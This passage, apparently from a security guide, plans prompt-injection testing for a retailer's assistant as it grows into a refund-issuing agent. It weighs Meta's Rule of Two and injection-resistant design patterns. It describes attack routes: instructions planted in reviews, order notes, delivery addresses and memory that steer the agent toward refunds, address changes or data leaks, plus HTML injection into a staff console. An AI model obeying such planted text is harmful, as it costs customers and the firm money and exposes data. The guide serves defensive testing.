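Staff can now give the assistant a customer's email. The assistant looks up the order, asks the courier about it, issues a refund if necessary and replies to the customer. Incoming email and the courier's MCP server bring the entry points to six. Outgoing email, requests to the courier and refunds bring the outlets to seven. The payment provider isn't an entry point because it returns only a code, which Larkfield's software turns into a fixed sentence. The total is 6 × 7 × 2 = 84.

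Only staff sessions can use the mailbox and refunds. A customer's session therefore has five entry points and five outlets, while a staff session has six entry points and five outlets:

5 × 5 + 6 × 5 = 55.

The testers need evidence before they remove a combination. For example, they send the gateway an address change with a staff login. If the gateway accepts it, Larkfield has a finding and the combinations go back on the list.

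The formula also misses attacks that pass through the model more than once. A customer could use the chat to put an instruction in the second line of an order's delivery address. Weeks later, the assistant might read that order in a staff session, where it can issue refunds. The testers have to add these attacks by hand, starting with those that cross from a customer's session to a staff one.

### Ranking by harm

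OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is everything an agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the security controls working. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

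The last of these is the easiest to apply to a single combination. If the agent can issue refunds alone, the maximum completed effect is lost money, but if a person has to approve each one, the effect is only a refund request. Approval has limits, though. In OpenAI's example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies, approving the reply doesn't undo the reading or stop the data from leaving another way.

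Larkfield's testers put a combination in the top group if someone other than the user can supply the text and the outlet can move money or goods, or send data to a stranger. The account version has two such combinations, because a review or an order note can cause an address change in a customer's session. The agent has 11. Three are in customer sessions, where reviews, order records and the courier's server can each lead to an address change. The other eight are in staff sessions, where those three sources and incoming email can each lead to an outgoing email or a refund.

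Larkfield's own documents rank lower. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a similar chatbot for a furniture retailer and rates the risk from internal documents as low, partly because the firm could probably trace a planted instruction to an employee. That rating assumes the documents don't include product reviews, so it doesn't apply to Larkfield's whole index.

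The testers plan 300 runs for each combination in the top group and 30 for each of the others. Thirty clean runs still allow a success rate of almost 10%, which is acceptable only where a success would do little harm. For the agent, this makes

11 × 300 + 44 × 30 = 4,620 runs.

Giving all 84 combinations 300 runs would take 25,200.

The testers also need more access as the assistant grows. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024) argues that AI assessments benefit particularly from white-box testing because models respond slowly and unpredictably, and someone has to read their answers. He asks clients for the model's initial instructions, its expected data formats and a description of the systems on either side of it. He also suggests interviewing the system's architect about attacks that would take a lot of effort to try.

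| Version | Combinations | Tests it adds | Tests it inherits | Access for the testers | Runs through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 4, of which 3 can occur | Direct injection; output encoding in the chat window and emails; separation of customers' chats; spending limits | Ordinary tests of the website and login | System prompt; two customer accounts and one staff account | 90 |
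| With document retrieval | 12, of which 9 can occur | Direct searches with each role's login; planted reviews; deleted and restricted files | All chatbot tests, with harmful text now also arriving in reviews | The index and the assembled prompts | 270 |
| With two account functions | 32, of which 24 can occur | Direct calls with each role's login; altered arguments; notes planted in orders | All earlier tests, with planted reviews now also aimed at the address change | The gateway, order database and logs | 1,260 |
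| Agent with connectors | 84, of which 55 can occur | Changed tool descriptions; excessive token permissions; refunds and outgoing email; interrupted tasks; chains across sessions | All earlier tests, with the old functions now also paired with the new ones | A test copy with stand-ins for payments and email; connector definitions; records of every tool call | 4,620 |

The number of combinations grows 21-fold from the first version to the last, and the number of runs about 51-fold. Testing hours need not grow at either rate, because a script can repeat a planted-review test overnight, whereas a person may need a day to build a hostile copy of the courier's server. Direct calls to the gateway also add work, though they need few repeats.

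A test inherited from an earlier stage can matter more at a later one. In the plain chatbot, an image in an answer could leak little except the customer's own conversation. With retrieval, it could also leak staff guidance, and in the agent, other customers' addresses. If the chat window loads images from outside sites, the testers should move the combinations that end in such an image into the top group.

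### Two cases where the count misleads

Suppose Larkfield keeps the plain chatbot but, instead of emailing transcripts, displays them in the console where staff issue refunds. The formula still gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, and the model can't call any functions. But if the console renders HTML from a transcript, a customer could use the chat to run a script in an employee's session and issue a refund. Lenovo's chatbot exposed its support staff in much the same way.

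The worst outcome is therefore as serious as one of the agent's, although the extra test is short. The testers only have to repeat the HTML check in the console, and should do this before any of the 90 runs. A scope based on the word "chatbot", or on which functions the model can call, would leave out the console. A list of outlets would include it, but should also record what each outlet's readers are allowed to do.

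Larkfield also builds a separate agent to watch competitors' prices. It reads six public shop websites and writes to seven spreadsheets, one for each product range. It serves two roles, buyers and managers, so it too has 6 × 7 × 2 = 84 combinations of website, spreadsheet and role. But the agent has no customer data or login credentials, and the spreadsheets keep every earlier version. An attacker could do little except enter a wrong price, which an employee could reverse.

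The testers can spend most of this test checking the limits on the agent. They look for credentials in its environment, try to reach an internal address from it, and restore an old spreadsheet. If the limits hold, a few dozen attacks through the model may be enough. This would change if Larkfield's website set its prices automatically from the spreadsheets, because restoring an old version wouldn't cancel orders that customers had already placed at the wrong price.

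Architecture is thus a good guide to which tests Larkfield needs, but a weaker guide to how much effort each deserves.

### The Rule of Two

A firm can also change the design so that there is less to test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
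- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. A spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read emails only from trusted senders, B by giving it no sensitive data, or C by requiring approval for emails to anyone the user hasn't marked as trusted.

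Larkfield's assistant has all three properties once it gains the account functions. It can't easily give up B, because it has to read orders. It could reduce A by excluding reviews and drivers' notes from any session that can change an address, but it would still read customers' messages, and Larkfield can't trust every customer. The most practical choice is to restrict C by having the customer confirm each new address on a page that the model doesn't control.

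The testers then spend less time searching for wording that fools the model and more time checking the confirmation. If nobody can skip it or reuse an old approval, the top two combinations need only 30 runs each, and the total for the account version falls from 1,260 to 720. The same change would reduce the agent's total to 1,650, but staff would have to approve every refund and outgoing email, and the testers would have to measure how often tired employees approve a bad one.

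Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session. For instance, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it opens an internal system. Testers should check that the agent can't regain that ability while text from the web is still in its context.

#### Objections to the rule

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft, whereas his lethal trifecta covers only data theft. The rule's diagram labelled every pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Willison soon pointed out, posting as simonw (2025) in a thread also titled *New prompt injection papers*, that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. He added that an exception for that pair would fix the error, but the rule would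 lose its simplicity.

A Larkfield agent that reads reviews and can take products off sale would have this problem, since one planted review might make it remove every product. Meta could reply that the agent also has B because the product catalogue is a sensitive system, but then the result depends on how a developer interprets "sensitive". The price-watching agent also has A and C, and it is low-risk because people can undo its changes, not because A and C are safe together. One of the rule's creators accepted the criticism, said the team had changed the diagram, and described the rule as a minimum level of security, not a sufficient one.

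Memory also complicates the rule, which applies to one session at a time. If an agent saves text from a web page and reads it the next day, the later session has A even if the agent opens no outside content. ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's memory in this way. A tester should therefore count memory as both an entry point and an outlet.

Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Meta also acknowledges that some background processes won't fit the rule because waiting for a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

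### Design patterns that reduce the scope

In their June 2025 paper, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They propose six design patterns. Larkfield could use them as follows:

| Pattern | How Larkfield could use it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | A customer's message can lead to the wrong action on the list |
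| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its sequence of calls before it reads any outside text | A note in an order can't add a refund to the plan, but can change what the reply says |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model scores each review in fixed categories, and ordinary code combines the scores | A dishonest review can still give its own product high scores |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the untrusted text, while the model with tools handles only a placeholder for the result | The text behind the placeholder may contain whatever the attacker wanted |
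| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before it reads any outside text | Planted text can still alter the data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the customer's message before the model words its answer | The message can still influence which search the model makes |

The action selector shrinks the scope most. If Larkfield used it for the account version, reviews, documents and order notes would no longer reach the model, leaving the chat box as the only entry point. The count would fall from 32 to 1 × 4 × 2 = 8. But the assistant could no longer summarise reviews or explain a driver's note, and it would reject requests that nobody had planned for.

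Excluding reviews from the agent is a milder change. It reduces the count from 84 to 70 (5 × 7 × 2) and the top group from 11 combinations to eight.

The dual LLM pattern changes what the testers check more than it changes the number of tests. They confirm that the model reading the reviews has no tools, then inspect the other model's input to check that it contains no review text. Brauchler illustrates a strict version with a shopper who wants a raincoat. One model reads the reviews, and the model that talks to the shopper receives only the product number of the recommended coat. A product number cannot contain an instruction, and the shopper has to confirm the purchase.

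A planted review can still influence which coat the model recommends. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. The attacker doesn't have to disguise the review as a command, because the model has to read it to make the decision. According to the paper, the decision should depend only on content relevant to the task. A tester can add a sentence to one review that urges the model to choose the coat but says nothing about its quality, and compare:

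effect = share of runs that recommend the coat with the sentence − share without it.

If the model recommends the coat in 26 of 40 runs with the sentence and 12 of 40 without it, the effect is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. This test wouldn't detect a false claim that the coat is waterproof, because the claim is relevant to the choice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe their patterns as having "provable resistance to prompt injection", but they work through ten applications on paper and don't report attack success rates. Any guarantee applies to the design, and a programmer can break it, for example by passing an error message from the model that reads reviews to the one with tools, so the testers still have to examine the code that separates the two models. The researchers also recommend combining patterns and doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models.

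Limiting what each action can do reduces the depth of testing needed without changing the count. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a human support worker, whom customers will sometimes deceive, and notes that separate software limits how much the worker can refund to each customer. If Larkfield's payment software limits refunds to £50 per customer per month, a successful injection costs at most that much per customer each month. The testers request a £51 refund, then two £30 refunds for the same customer, since a limit on individual payments alone would allow both. They also try small refunds to many customers, because Larkfield would need a limit on total daily refunds to stop those.
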